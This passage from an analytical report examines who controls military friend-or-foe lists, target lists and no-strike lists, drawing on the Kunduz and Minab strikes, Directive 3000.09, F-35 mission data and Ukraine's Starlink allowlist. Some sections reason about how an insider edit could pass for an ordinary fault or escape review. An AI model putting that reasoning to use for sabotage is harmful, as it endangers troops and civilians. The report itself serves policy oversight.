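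U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites poor joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion in the group, but doesn't mention the IFF. The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failure contributed, but then describes the IFF malfunction. The Navy has since spent over $55 million on correcting deficiencies in Aegis, and a Navy officer told reporters, including TWZ, that the IFF problem was "across the board", not just on cruisers. So the equipment probably did contribute, even if a better-informed crew would have coped with it.

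That last detail matters for control of the lists because ships that run the same software can all lose their friend labels in the same way, whereas one captain's bad decision applies to one ship. An edit to the shared software could also affect every ship that runs it.

### The losses of 2026

Two friendly-fire cases from the war with Iran remain much less clear. On 2 March 2026, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from the US command for the Middle East, attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defenses.

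Unnamed sources soon told the Wall Street Journal that the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles at the American jets. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) speculates that wrong IFF codes or a malfunction may have been the initial cause. But it adds that an IFF failure would not be enough reason to fire, because Western air forces normally require a pilot to identify an aircraft by eye if other methods fail.

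In September, Valduga (2026) wrote in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that public information still did not fully explain the misidentification of the three F-15Es. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the jets as losses to friendly fire but gives no cause.

On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. Two days later, Central Command announced a preliminary finding of "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) noted that it was unclear whether anything had hit the jet directly. *Why Modern Militaries Still Struggle with Friendly Fire* (Abraham, 2026)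 reports that an official has since confirmed to the Associated Press that American forces fired on the jet.

"Incorrect targeting" could describe a missing IFF reply, a pilot who selected the wrong track or misheard a controller, or a missile that locked on to the wrong aircraft. Abraham reports that the Pentagon is adopting the phrase in place of "friendly fire" generally, so it doesn't indicate the cause. The full investigation continues, and there is no good reason to blame IFF for either case until the findings are released.

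### Friendly drones and open gates

Counter-drone systems face the same problem with smaller aircraft. A base may want to shoot down a stranger's drone but spare its own drones, police drones and a drone flown by a surveyor with a permit. The simplest friend list contains serial numbers. American rules, known as Remote ID, require most drones to broadcast an identifying number by radio, and software can look that number up. But the broadcast doesn't prove that the number belongs to the drone sending it, just as Maria's badge at the depot gate wouldn't prove who she was without the fingerprint check.

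The effect of the lookup again depends on how closely the system ties it to the weapon. The software may show a listed drone in green, refuse to target it, or automatically act against every drone that is not on the list. The type of weapon also matters, because a gun can spare one drone and hit the one beside it, while a jammer that drowns out a radio band affects every drone that relies on that band. Blocking the jammer to protect a friendly drone may therefore also protect an intruder nearby, and an operator who overrides the block to stop the intruder may bring down both drones.

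The Customs and Border Protection drone that the US military shot down with a laser in February 2026 was friendly in the ordinary sense, since it belonged to another agency of the same government. Public reporting does not establish that the laser's crew had a friend list that was supposed to include other agencies' drones, and without one the shootdown was not a friend-list failure. The case does show that a drone can be lawful and friendly but still unknown to the people with the weapon. The Pentagon's December 2025 guidance treats "unauthorized" surveillance as a sign of a threat, but that judgment also depends on whether the observer has heard about the authorization.

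A friend label is usually a reason for a gun not to fire, but at an automatic gate it opens the barrier. A false friend entry therefore lets a stranger in without anybody having to make a decision. If the gate only shows Maria's photograph to a guard who then presses a button, the label is advice, and the guard may notice that the person in the car isn't Maria. A canceled badge can keep the barrier shut even if the guard knows Maria and wants to let her in. Gates also need a default rule for power failures. Designers often make doors on escape routes unlock when the power goes off so that people can escape a fire, which means anyone can get in through them until the power returns.

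Gates have one advantage over weapons: ordinary use tests the list every day. If a clerk deletes Maria by mistake, she will complain when the gate refuses her the next morning. If a drone or aircraft loses its friend label, the error comes to light only if someone challenges the craft and reports the result. False additions to a list, like copied keys, give nobody a reason to complain.

### Could an edit pass for a fault?

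None of the three completed inquiries, as published or reported, found that anyone had deliberately altered a label, code or rule. Broken equipment, poor communication and bad decisions explain the events well enough, so these cases are not evidence that anyone has used a friend-or-foe list to cause a shootdown.

The Tornado and Gettysburg incidents are evidence of how long a missing friend label can go unnoticed, and by whom. The Tornado's crew never learned that their IFF had failed. On the Gettysburg, some sailors were familiar with the fault, but the ones who needed to know about it weren't. If an insider had disabled the friend labels on such a ship, the sailors would probably have assumed it was the usual fault. On a ship where IFF almost never failed, they might have called a technician, so ordinary maintenance provides some protection against sabotage.

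An insider might also hope that investigators would misread the evidence afterward, and past cases give some support for this. In 1994 the head of the accident board wrongly explained the missing response, despite having the helicopters' codes and a large body of testimony. The power failure in the Tornado was suspected but not confirmed. However, neither board was investigating a suspected crime. An edit also changes the stored list, which a power failure does not, so investigators who have a trustworthy earlier copy can compare the two.

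Removing a friend label would also have been an unreliable way to get a particular aircraft shot down. The Black Hawks might have survived if either pilot had made a second pass, or if one controller had spoken up. The Gettysburg did not fire on a third friendly jet it was tracking that night. An insider could not have arranged all the other failures, most of which depended on people who meant no harm. Automatic operation removes many of those chances to intervene. In that mode, an insider who can change the classification criteria needs only a target that meets the new criteria and a crew that doesn't stop the launch in time.

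## Who may change military target lists and no-strike lists

The classification criteria in a Patriot battery describe types of target. For planned strikes, armed forces also keep lists of particular buildings and other places. Each entry passes through several offices before it reaches a weapon, and the people who can change it along the way often don't know whether it is correct.

### One entry's path to a weapon

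In a hypothetical example, an American analyst studies satellite photographs of a foreign port and concludes that a warehouse there holds naval mines. The analyst records the warehouse and its coordinates in a database and puts the evidence in an electronic target folder. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online* says such a folder must show why a building is, for example, a weapons cache and not a general store.

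A military unit or an intelligence office then nominates the warehouse as a target. During vetting, intelligence analysts check whether the information about it is accurate. During validation, staff officers and lawyers ask whether a strike would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3370.01*, which sets standards for this work, covers vetting, validation and target list management in a single enclosure. The commander of the operation approves a ranked list of targets, planners match each one to a weapon, and someone loads the coordinates into a missile or an aircraft's computer.

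The commander's staff can take the warehouse off the list if it burns down or becomes a clinic. Removing it doesn't necessarily correct the database, which an intelligence agency maintains. If the old record stays there, next year's planners may nominate the warehouse again.

A false entry could get through even with so many people involved. For example, the analyst might confuse the warehouse with the school next door and write down the school's coordinates. The table shows which steps could catch this mistake.

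| Step | Who does it | What they examine | Could it catch the mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nomination | Military unit or intelligence office | The database record | No; it repeats the record |
| Vetting | Intelligence analysts | The evidence behind the record | Yes, with new evidence; not by rereading the folder |
| Validation | Staff officers and lawyers | Law, rules and the commander's aims | Rarely; they rely on the folder's description |
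| No-strike comparison | Targeting staff | A separate list of protected places | Yes, if the school is on that list |
| Approval | Commander | The ranked list and summaries | Rarely |
| Final identification | Aircrew or weapon operator | The place itself | Yes, if they can see it and know what it should look like |

If an analyst reports that a building is full of naval mines, a lawyer will correctly conclude that such a building is a lawful target. This legal review does not check whether the mines are there. Only vetting, the no-strike comparison and final identification can add facts about the building that the analyst did not supply.

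Two of those three don't always happen. Vetting is optional under current US doctrine, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation that The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarizes. A former senior intelligence official told the newspaper that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable for a commander. There is no final identification when a cruise missile flies to stored coordinates, because nobody is there to look. NATO members don't fully agree on when forces must identify a target. In *AJP-3.9* (2016), NATO's targeting doctrine, Italy recorded a reservation that the requirement to always identify the target at the planning and execution stage applies only to "dynamic" targeting, which deals with targets that turn up during an operation.

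### Who keeps the no-strike list

A separate chain of offices manages the no-strike list. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3160.01B* (2015) has separate headings for nominating a place, verifying it, approving the list, distributing it and changing a place's status. The US regional command that runs the operations keeps the list with help from intelligence agencies, and aid organizations often supply the coordinates of their own hospitals. A place's status may change for legitimate reasons. For example, a hospital can lose its protection if troops start fighting from it.

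A no-strike list also needs staff to find places that belong on it. Michigan Public (2026) carried a report that the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams help compile no-strike lists, which include schools and religious sites, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut these teams by 90%. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reported that senior officers had advised him to keep the program and that the Pentagon might restore part of it. With fewer staff, the list can become outdated without anyone editing it, because nobody adds new schools when they open.

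According to Germany's reservation to NATO doctrine, the North Atlantic Council, a political body where every member state has a seat, designates the protected entities that make up the alliance's no-strike list. A single headquarters therefore can't decide what belongs on it. Germany also wanted it to be "crystal clear" that attacking a listed place doesn't always break the law, because the council may have listed it for policy reasons. A hospital has legal protection whether or not it is listed, so deleting its entry doesn't make an attack lawful, though it does make one more likely.

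In a planned campaign, forces aim weapons only at places on the target list, so the no-strike list matters mostly when a place is on both lists or is close to a target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), the American doctrine for joint targeting, added a discussion of how the two lists relate. Even a careful comparison of the lists can miss a conflict. For example, if the no-strike list records a large clinic as a single point at its front gate, and the software checks for protected points within 100 meters of the aim point, a missile aimed at a wing 180 meters from the gate will not trigger a warning.

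### Kunduz: a correct list that the crew didn't have

Early on 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity that ran the hospital, counted 42 dead. MSF had given the US military the coordinates, and the hospital was on the no-strike list.

The gunship's crew did not have the list. According to the US military's investigation, they took off more than an hour early to help troops on the ground, without their usual briefing or the data that would have shown the hospital. During the flight, an equipment failure stopped the aircraft from sending or receiving electronic messages, so headquarters couldn't send the missing data.

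The crew meant to strike another building, which Taliban fighters had reportedly seized, and had received the correct coordinates for it. But the aircraft had moved away from a suspected missile threat, which made its sensors less accurate. When the crew entered the coordinates, the sensors pointed at an open field. The crew searched nearby for a large building that matched the description sent from the ground, and settled on the hospital.

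About a minute before firing, the gunship's crew gave headquarters at Bagram air base the coordinates of the building it was about to attack. Headquarters had the no-strike list, but nobody there noticed that the coordinates matched an entry on it. MSF staff telephoned the military during the attack, but headquarters did not understand the mistake until the gunship had stopped firing.

An audit the next morning would have found nothing wrong with the no-strike list. But the list had not reached the aircraft, and nobody had checked the coordinates against it in time.

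### Minab: a correction that never reached the list

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. *USIR260228a* (2026), an assessment by the civilian harm monitor Airwars, reports that at least 157 people died, most of them children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

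The school building was once part of a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The New York Times (2026) reported that it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images also showed new public entrances, a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. But the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) gave Central Command, the headquarters that ran the war, data that still labeled the building a military target. Investigators did not yet know how the old data came to be sent or whether the agency had newer information, according to The Irish Times' *US at fault in strike on school in Iran, preliminary inquiry says* (2026). A person familiar with the strike told The Washington Post (2026) that there was at first "some confusion on why it was on the target list".

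According to press reports cited in a letter from some two dozen U.S. senators (2026), at least one analyst noted in 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school. The analyst made the note in a digital intelligence tool that was not connected to the authoritative targeting database, so it never reached the people choosing targets. Staff reviewed the site several more times in later years without updating the database.

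Those reviews may have made matters worse, because someone who saw that colleagues had confirmed the target several times would have had more confidence in it, even if each had only reread the same old record. Senator Kaine (2026), in a separate letter to Hegseth, asked what formal procedures analysts have for challenging a target and what review follows a challenge.

The case centers on the Modernized Integrated Database, which The Decoder describes as a 1980s system that still depends heavily on manual input. GAO's *Defense Intelligence* (2020) warned more than five years before the strike that the database could not meet current needs. Its replacement is years behind schedule. The Los Angeles Times found that at least two intelligence databases had never been connected to the authoritative one.

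The entry's age alone should have raised doubts, and the software apparently flagged it. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that these warnings were part of the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. Sources said the commanders ignored them for "expediency", in a rush to produce targets for the start of the war. In the terms used for the depot's gun, the warnings were advice, so commanders could override them.

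AI may have added to the rush. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude model, working inside the Maven system, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. However, the failures investigators have reportedly identified are a missed note and databases that didn't exchange data. Software that proposes targets from an outdated record can quickly repeat the record's error, but a person using the same record could also make that error.

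Much of this account still depends on anonymous sources. Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the government had not directly accepted blame or released its findings. An officer from outside Central Command had submitted a report in April, and according to Cohen, Central Command was still holding it three months later. The command had also limited the investigators' interviews to a handful of officers, and nobody had ordered the detailed DIA review that usually follows a noteworthy strike. A US official told Cohen that the independent investigation replaced that review and that the delay came from failures that went back years. That may be true, but Central Command's own decisions are in question, and it has controlled the evidence about them for months.

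### Writing an entry and making it count

The staff who put the Kunduz hospital on the no-strike list were authorized to edit it and did so correctly, but they had no power over whether a gunship took off without the data. In the Minab case, the analyst could write in one tool, only the database's keepers could change the official record, and other officials decided whether to connect the two. Commanders could then go ahead despite a warning. All of these people had some control over what the missile hit.

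An insider who blocks a true entry could therefore have much the same effect as one who adds a false entry. A correction stuck in the wrong system looks like an ordinary backlog, and comparing the official list with its approved version would show no change. There is no evidence that anyone at Kunduz or Minab did this on purpose, but the two cases suggest that colleagues probably would not have noticed if someone had.

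Connecting every database would help corrections reach the weapons, but false entries would spread just as fast, including those from a dishonest informant. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send any anomalies to a person for review. If the system instead removed targets automatically, anyone able to alter a public map could protect a missile depot by marking it as a school.

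### What Directive 3000.09 requires when a target set changes

The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons cover some changes of this kind. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current version of U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, requires three officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Three officials must approve it again before the military fields it, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

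A modified weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms or intended target sets "substantially differ" from the approved ones, so that it falls outside the scope of the earlier approval. The same applies to substantial changes in its missions, its operating environments or the enemy countermeasures its designers expect.

Many weapons don't need this senior review. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons and operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles against objects such as missiles and drones. The depot's gun would probably be exempt as long as it fires only at drones. It would lose the exemption if someone changed its settings to fire at people, and the directive makes the regional commander responsible for preventing such a change without approval. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

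The directive requires that the staff who work with a weapon be able to examine, audit and explain its technology and data sources. It also requires cybersecurity and anti-tamper mechanisms proportionate to the harm that could result if "unauthorized parties" interfered with the weapon. After the weapon is fielded, testers must check that further changes have not weakened critical safety features.

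These requirements are useful, but they protect better against an outside attacker than an insider. A targeting officer with a valid account is an authorized party, at least until someone proves otherwise. Making data "auditable" allows a change to be examined afterward, but doesn't by itself stop one officer from making the change alone, as dual authorization would. The directive also defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that "commanders or operators did not intend" to target. If a disloyal commander deliberately points a weapon at loyal troops, the attack may not meet that definition, because the operator and the weapon may both do what the commander intended.

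The directive requires officials to verify, before an autonomous weapon is fielded, that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. This is sensible, because a weapon that fires on ambulances, for example, should not take months to fix. But whoever controls the reprogramming can also introduce such behavior quickly.

The White House has since ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive. Sari's paper still uses the 2023 version, although the paper cites a web page checked on 19 August 2026.

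### Does a routine edit trigger a review?

Suppose the three officials have approved a drone that searches an area for air defense radars and attacks them without an operator's approval. If a clerk adds the location of a newly discovered radar to its search plan, the change almost certainly needs no senior review, because the drone's purpose is to find radars in new places.

Next, the clerk adds the signal of a new radar model. If the officials approved the drone for "air defense radars", the approval probably covers the new model. If they approved it for three named models, the new one may fall outside the approval. The answer depends on the approval's wording, which outsiders usually can't read. If the clerk adds fuel trucks, the target set is plainly different, so the change should go back to the officials.

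Deleting a hospital from the no-strike list is a harder case. The drone still hunts only radars, so its intended target set is the same on paper. But if its software had blocked attacks within 300 meters of that hospital, the drone may now attack a radar parked beside it. On a plain reading of the directive, this edit alone would not trigger a new senior review, though the law of war and the rules for no-strike lists would still apply.

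Small edits can also add up. If a unit adds one vehicle type a month, each addition may look too small to be substantial. The directive requires a comparison with the weapon that officials originally approved, so the total should eventually require a new review. That will happen only if someone keeps the original target set and compares it with the current one. A working group can advise on whether a weapon needs approval when a military service or defense agency asks, so the organization that wants the change will often be the first to judge whether it needs permission.

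Neither the Kunduz strike nor the Minab strike would have required the senior review. A person aimed the gunship at Kunduz, and a cruise missile sent to coordinates chosen by planners, as at Minab, counts as semi-autonomous. The targeting database is not a weapon system. Much of the military's targeting takes place outside the strictest requirement of Directive 3000.09, so the directive can't be relied on to protect friend-or-foe lists in general.

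### Deveraux's rules for using autonomous weapons

Deveraux (2026) argues in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, that the directive covers the development of autonomous weapons in detail but gives commanders little guidance on using them. Deveraux holds that people always control such weapons because they design them, give them missions and decide when and where to use them, and that the debate has focused too much on whether an operator can intervene in the last moments before a strike.

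Deveraux proposes four pillars. Certification means training and qualifying the people who plan for or use the weapons. Authority covers what a commander must do before a launch. Deveraux thinks certified staff who have planned a lawful attack have already exercised the human judgment that the directive demands, and warns against keeping the power to launch at unnecessarily high levels of command. Restrictions limit the types of targets and situations, with a checklist for each mission. Accountability requires procedures for reporting and investigating unintended engagements, possibly with a database of mishaps like the one the military keeps for aviation safety.

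The emphasis on planning fits what happened at Minab, where the decisive errors came long before launch. But Minab also weakens the claim that a proper planning process supplies enough judgment, because the planners were presumably qualified and the target had passed several reviews. Staff can follow a checklist perfectly and still rely on a false record, so the checklist would have to require them to check how old the evidence is and who last looked at the place itself.

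Moving authority downward lets junior commanders react faster, and they may know the area better than a distant headquarters. But it would also let more people launch on their own authority, and a disloyal commander would have fewer superiors to get past. The accountability pillar might do more against misuse, since Deveraux wants organizations outside the unit to understand their part in an investigation. The delay over the Minab report suggests that those organizations would also need access to the evidence without having to ask the command under investigation.

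### Who "selects" the target?

Sari treats the division of labor as a legal question. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the duty is also part of customary international law. The duty is fairly easy to apply when an officer picks one bunker, but an autonomous weapon receives a category, such as "enemy rocket launchers", and then finds a particular launcher that its operator may never have seen.

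Military target selection gradually narrows a pool of candidates, and with an autonomous weapon, both people and machines do some of the narrowing. Sari rejects a narrower reading of "select", in which only the weapon selects, when it picks out a particular launcher, because that reading ignores the person who chose the target category.

Sari divides the duty to verify into four parts. Someone or something must gather information, assess its reliability, decide whether the target is legally a military objective, and establish which individual object the weapon is about to hit. An operator can settle before launch that rocket launchers are military objectives, but can't yet know whether the object the weapon finds an hour later will be one. Sari concludes that nobody can fully meet the duty when activating the weapon, and that it continues until the weapon has identified its actual target.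 The ICRC, as Sari reads its position, expects the operator to complete the verification before launch and holds that no one may ever delegate legal assessments to a machine.

The ICRC's view has the advantage of making a particular person clearly responsible. It would also rule out many weapons that search for their own targets, which may be the intention. Sari's view fits the way these weapons work, but it leaves part of the verification to a machine that compares sensor data with a stored profile. If someone has altered the profile to describe ambulances, the weapon will confirm an ambulance as a match. The comparison after launch then depends on the old data as much as the repeated reviews of the school in Minab did.

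Different parts of the duty failed in the two disasters. At Kunduz, the Americans had correct coordinates for the building they meant to hit, but the crew identified the wrong one. In Minab, if the reports are accurate, the missile hit a building on the target list whose description was at least ten years out of date. A better camera on the weapon might have helped in Kunduz, but in Minab it would have helped only if the weapon, or someone watching through it, had been allowed to reject a listed target.

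## Control by suppliers and foreign governments

The Pentagon writes its own target lists, sometimes badly, but many armed forces depend on someone else for at least part of theirs. A foreign government may restrict who can write the threat library for a fighter jet, or a company may decide which radios can use a network. The operator then shares control over whom its own equipment treats as a friend.

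### Shutdown, stale data and altered entries

Suppose the depot bought its gun from a foreign company. The company writes the library of drone types and adds a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The gun rejects any library without a valid signature. The company also keeps the gate's allowlist on its own servers abroad. The depot's staff can ask for changes to the library or the list, but only the company can make them.

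If the company's government has a dispute with the depot's government, the company might send a command that turns the gun off. Or it might stop sending updates, so that the gun still recognizes last year's drones but not the models that smugglers bought last week. It might also send a correctly signed new library that lists one type of foreign drone as a friend.

| Supplier's action | When protection fails | What the crew notices |
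|---|---|---|
| Remote shutdown | At once | The gun stops working |
| Refusal to update | Gradually, as new threats appear | Updates stop arriving |
| Altered entry | When that type of drone next appears | Perhaps nothing until then |

The depot could block a shutdown command by disconnecting the gun from outside networks, but this would not fix an altered entry or a missing update. To find an altered entry, the staff would need to be able to read the library and know what it should contain. To replace a missing update, they would also need permission to write one or a way around the signature check.

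### Who writes the F-35's mission data

Many US allies fly the F-35, an American stealth fighter. Its mission data files help pilots recognize and counter threats, according to Aronson's *Italians produce first F-35 MDF*. After a flight, the pilots review their recordings and tell the developers how well the file worked.

US government policy requires developers to do this work inside the United States. A center at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, open since 2016, houses teams from seven partner countries. Norway and Italy share a laboratory there. Engineers feed simulated threats into the jet's electronic warfare equipment and watch what a pilot would see on the cockpit screen. The first Italian arrived in 2017. The Italian team grew to eight people and has since finished the first mission data file that Italy has produced itself. The Italian forces' next step was to load the file onto their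 jets and test it in the field.

Another laboratory at Eglin, run by Britain, Australia and Canada, is now a military unit called 80 Squadron. According to *Allies Strengthen F-35 Mission Data Partnership*, an article on the F-35 program's website, the squadron develops, verifies and validates the files for all three countries.

The partners can therefore write their own descriptions of threats. If an enemy radar starts using a new signal, Italian engineers should be able to add it to the Italian file themselves. But the partners have much less control over the software that reads the file, and none over access to Eglin. If the United States shut a partner out of the base, that country's jets would still have their last file, but its engineers would lose the equipment they use to test new ones.

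The F-35 receives software updates through a cloud-based network that the United States is gradually replacing. Trevithick (2026), in *F-35 Software Could Be Jailbreaked Like An iPhone*, reports that crews also use this network to load planning data before a mission, including details of enemy air defenses, and to send back intelligence afterward. The planning system uses these data to suggest a route into enemy territory. A pilot can still fly without the data, but the enemy has a better chance of detecting the jet and shooting it down. Some countries, including the Netherlands, have put firewalls around parts of their reprogramming work to protect national secrets, but they still do the work in the United States, under the supervision of the US military and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin.

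Israel is the only country known to have negotiated the right to install its own software on its F-35s. It can also operate them outside the American network and do its own heavy maintenance. Maintenance matters as much as software, because a country that could rewrite every file but not repair an engine would soon have no working aircraft.

### The "kill switch" and the "jailbreak"

In 2025, many reports suggested that the United States could remotely disable foreign F-35s with a hidden "kill switch". Trevithick calls these rumors "completely unsubstantiated". An official denial can't fully reassure buyers who aren't free to take the software apart, but their suspicion isn't evidence of a kill switch.

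The Dutch state secretary for defense, Gijs Tuinman, said on a podcast in February 2026 that "you can jailbreak an F-35 just like an iPhone", meaning that an operator could break the manufacturer's lock and install other software. He gave no details and may have been speaking figuratively. He also said that an F-35 that got no more updates would still be better than other types of fighter jet.

That may be true for some time. A threat library still works after the updates stop, and most enemy radars won't change immediately. But the jet will gradually meet more signals that its library describes wrongly or not at all. Breaking the lock would let Dutch engineers load a new library, but they would still need to find out what the new signals look like and test the library.

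Trevithick's argument is narrower and more convincing than the rumors of a kill switch. The United States doesn't need one, because foreign F-35s depend on maintenance and spare parts that fall under American export controls, and the jets would soon be grounded without them. A jailbreak would not produce any parts, and it might provoke Washington into cutting off the supply and Lockheed Martin into taking legal action.

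The evidence is stronger for some of the three kinds of control than for others. The F-35's dependence on American updates and parts is well documented, but the claim that the aircraft can be shut down remotely is a rumor. Partner countries have real power over the content of their own files through the partner laboratories, and Trevithick reports no case in which the United States secretly altered one of those files.

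### Turkey's claim about Israeli aircraft

In September 2011, when relations between Turkey and Israel were very bad, the Turkish newspaper Star Gazete claimed that the American IFF in Turkey's F-16s classed Israel as a friend and so prevented the jets from firing at Israeli targets automatically. Ynetnews' *Turkish warplanes now able to fire at Israeli targets* relayed the story. The Turkish company ASELSAN had reportedly built a replacement that let Turkey control the list, on orders from Prime Minister Recep Tayyip Erdogan's office. The replacement was also to go into Turkish ships and submarines.

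The Aviationist's *Turkish F-16s now able to hit Israeli planes* (2011) objected that IFF is not connected to an aircraft's weapons, at least on most types its author knew. An F-16 pilot told the site that the decision to shoot down a friendly plane is up to the pilot. Air forces have good reason to allow this, because they may one day have to shoot down a hijacked plane that identifies itself as friendly. The site added that an aircraft on an attack mission will probably have its IFF on standby, in which case Israeli jets would have appeared to the Turkish pilots as unknowns rather than friends.

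This objection isn't conclusive. The pilot said "as far as I know", and the site asked readers to write in if they knew more about the Turkish jets. Engineers can build a block that stops a weapon from firing at a labeled friend, as in the depot's gun.

But the newspaper's story also conflicts with how encrypted IFF works, because the interrogator checks for a key rather than a country. An Israeli jet would have answered as a friend only if it had a key that the Turkish jets accepted. Whoever issued the keys could therefore have separated the two air forces by giving them different ones, without changing the equipment. Ynetnews cited no test, document or named official to support the claim.

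The weapon lock is therefore unproven and probably didn't exist. Turkey still had a reason to want its own IFF, because it would then depend less on American keys.

### Ukraine's list of Starlink terminals

Ukraine has experienced dependence on a supplier more directly. Its armed forces rely heavily on Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. Russian troops also obtained Starlink terminals. They began using them to guide drones on a large scale in December 2025, according to *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis* (Khimich, 2026). These drones fly low and resist jamming, and an operator can steer them in real time from far away. On 26 January 2026, one of them circled over Kyiv for several hours.

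An emergency speed limit came first. The Record's *Ukraine tightens controls on Starlink terminals to counter Russian drones* cites a preliminary limit of about 75 kilometers per hour, which is slower than Russian strike drones usually fly. A terminal on a faster drone would lose its connection. The limit also affected some Ukrainian units, and an adviser to the defense minister apologized to them, according to Euromaidan Press' *Can Starlink block Russian drones?*

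The allowlist followed in early February. To add a terminal, an owner first finds its identifying numbers in the app or on the box. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Countering russian drones* describes the next step for each type of owner. Civilians go to a government service center with an identity document and a taxpayer number, and must bring all their terminals if they have more than one. Businesses and public servants apply online. Soldiers who own terminals register them in a military app, and communications officers enter their units' terminals in DELTA, the armed forces' battle management system. Military units don't have to disclose their account details.

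Ukraine compiles the list of approved terminal numbers, but the list has an effect only if SpaceX, an American company, chooses to enforce it. SpaceX does this by letting the listed terminals connect to its satellites and blocking every other terminal in Ukraine.

Because the default is to refuse, any Ukrainian unit that failed to register its terminals would lose its connection, and there was a real danger that some would. One soldier told Euromaidan Press that half of the equipment was "off the books", and earlier attempts to collect the terminals' numbers had been hampered by soldiers' fear of losing them if they told their commanders. *Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026) puts the number of terminals in Ukraine at about 200,000 by the fall of 2025, only half of which had come through official channels.

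Mykhailo Fedorov, the defense minister at the time, reported "quick results" against Russian drones but gave no figures. He was describing the first emergency measures, so his remark is better evidence that the speed limit worked than that the allowlist did. The effects of the two would be hard to separate because they began within days of each other and registered terminals also had to stay below a low speed.

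### False registrations

Russia then tried to get its own terminals onto the list. On 25 July 2026, the SSU, Ukraine's security service, announced that it had arrested a man in Dnipro who had allegedly registered more than 1,000 terminals for Russian forces. The SSU said that Russian intelligence had recruited him through Telegram channels offering "easy money", and that he had registered the terminals at post office branches using other people's personal data. The agency blocked all of the terminals but did not explain how it had discovered the scheme.

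There have been many smaller cases. In October, the agency arrested an 18-year-old who had allegedly registered 15 terminals in the names of relatives and acquaintances and prepared false details for 133 more. 24 Канал's *Намеревался активировать 148 терминалов* (2026) also mentions four other recent arrests, and earlier schemes in which recruits were promised $50 or more per registration. The SSU has accused two unemployed people in Kyiv of registering over 70 terminals with forged passports. It also says it caught a woman in Kropyvnytskyi who had registered one terminal and was trying to recruit four acquaintances.

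These are accusations by a wartime security service, not convictions, but the cases come from several regions and follow a similar pattern, so it would be surprising if they were all mistaken. Russian attempts to get onto the list through recruited locals are well documented, but the number of terminals that reached Russian troops is less certain. Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, has said that terminals ordered through Ukraine were smuggled to Russian forces in the east, according to РБК-Україна's *Активував росіянам понад 1000 Starlink. СБУ затримала агента РФ у Дніпрі* (2026).

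A clerk can check that an applicant's papers are genuine and that the terminal's number is correct, but cannot know who will be using the terminal a month later. A copied IFF key causes the same problem, because a valid key doesn't show who is using it.

Spot checks would have been of limited use. If 1,000 of the 200,000 terminals on the list are false, or one in 200, an inspector who picks 100 entries at random has about a 60% chance of picking no false ones (0.995^100 ≈ 0.61). An inspector who did pick a false entry would still have to find the terminal itself to tell that it was false, because the entry looks like any other.

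SpaceX may have better evidence. An American engineer serving in Ukraine told Euromaidan Press that the company knows exactly where its terminals are. A listed terminal that stays deep in Russian-held territory for a week ought to raise suspicion, but one that crosses the front for an hour could be on a Ukrainian drone.

Khimich argues that a service that sells freely to civilians can't reliably keep its military uses from an enemy. The list still had some effect, although it didn't keep Russia out. Russian intelligence had to find and pay recruits, and when the authorities uncovered the Dnipro scheme, they could block over 1,000 terminals together.

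### A speed limit on Ukraine's own drones

Ukraine's drones could fly faster than the emergency speed limit because they had access to Starshield, a military version of Starlink that SpaceX provides mainly to the Pentagon. Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) explains that this access kept Ukrainian terminals working when the limits of early 2026 affected Russian ones. Starshield access was in effect a second friend list that Ukraine did not control.

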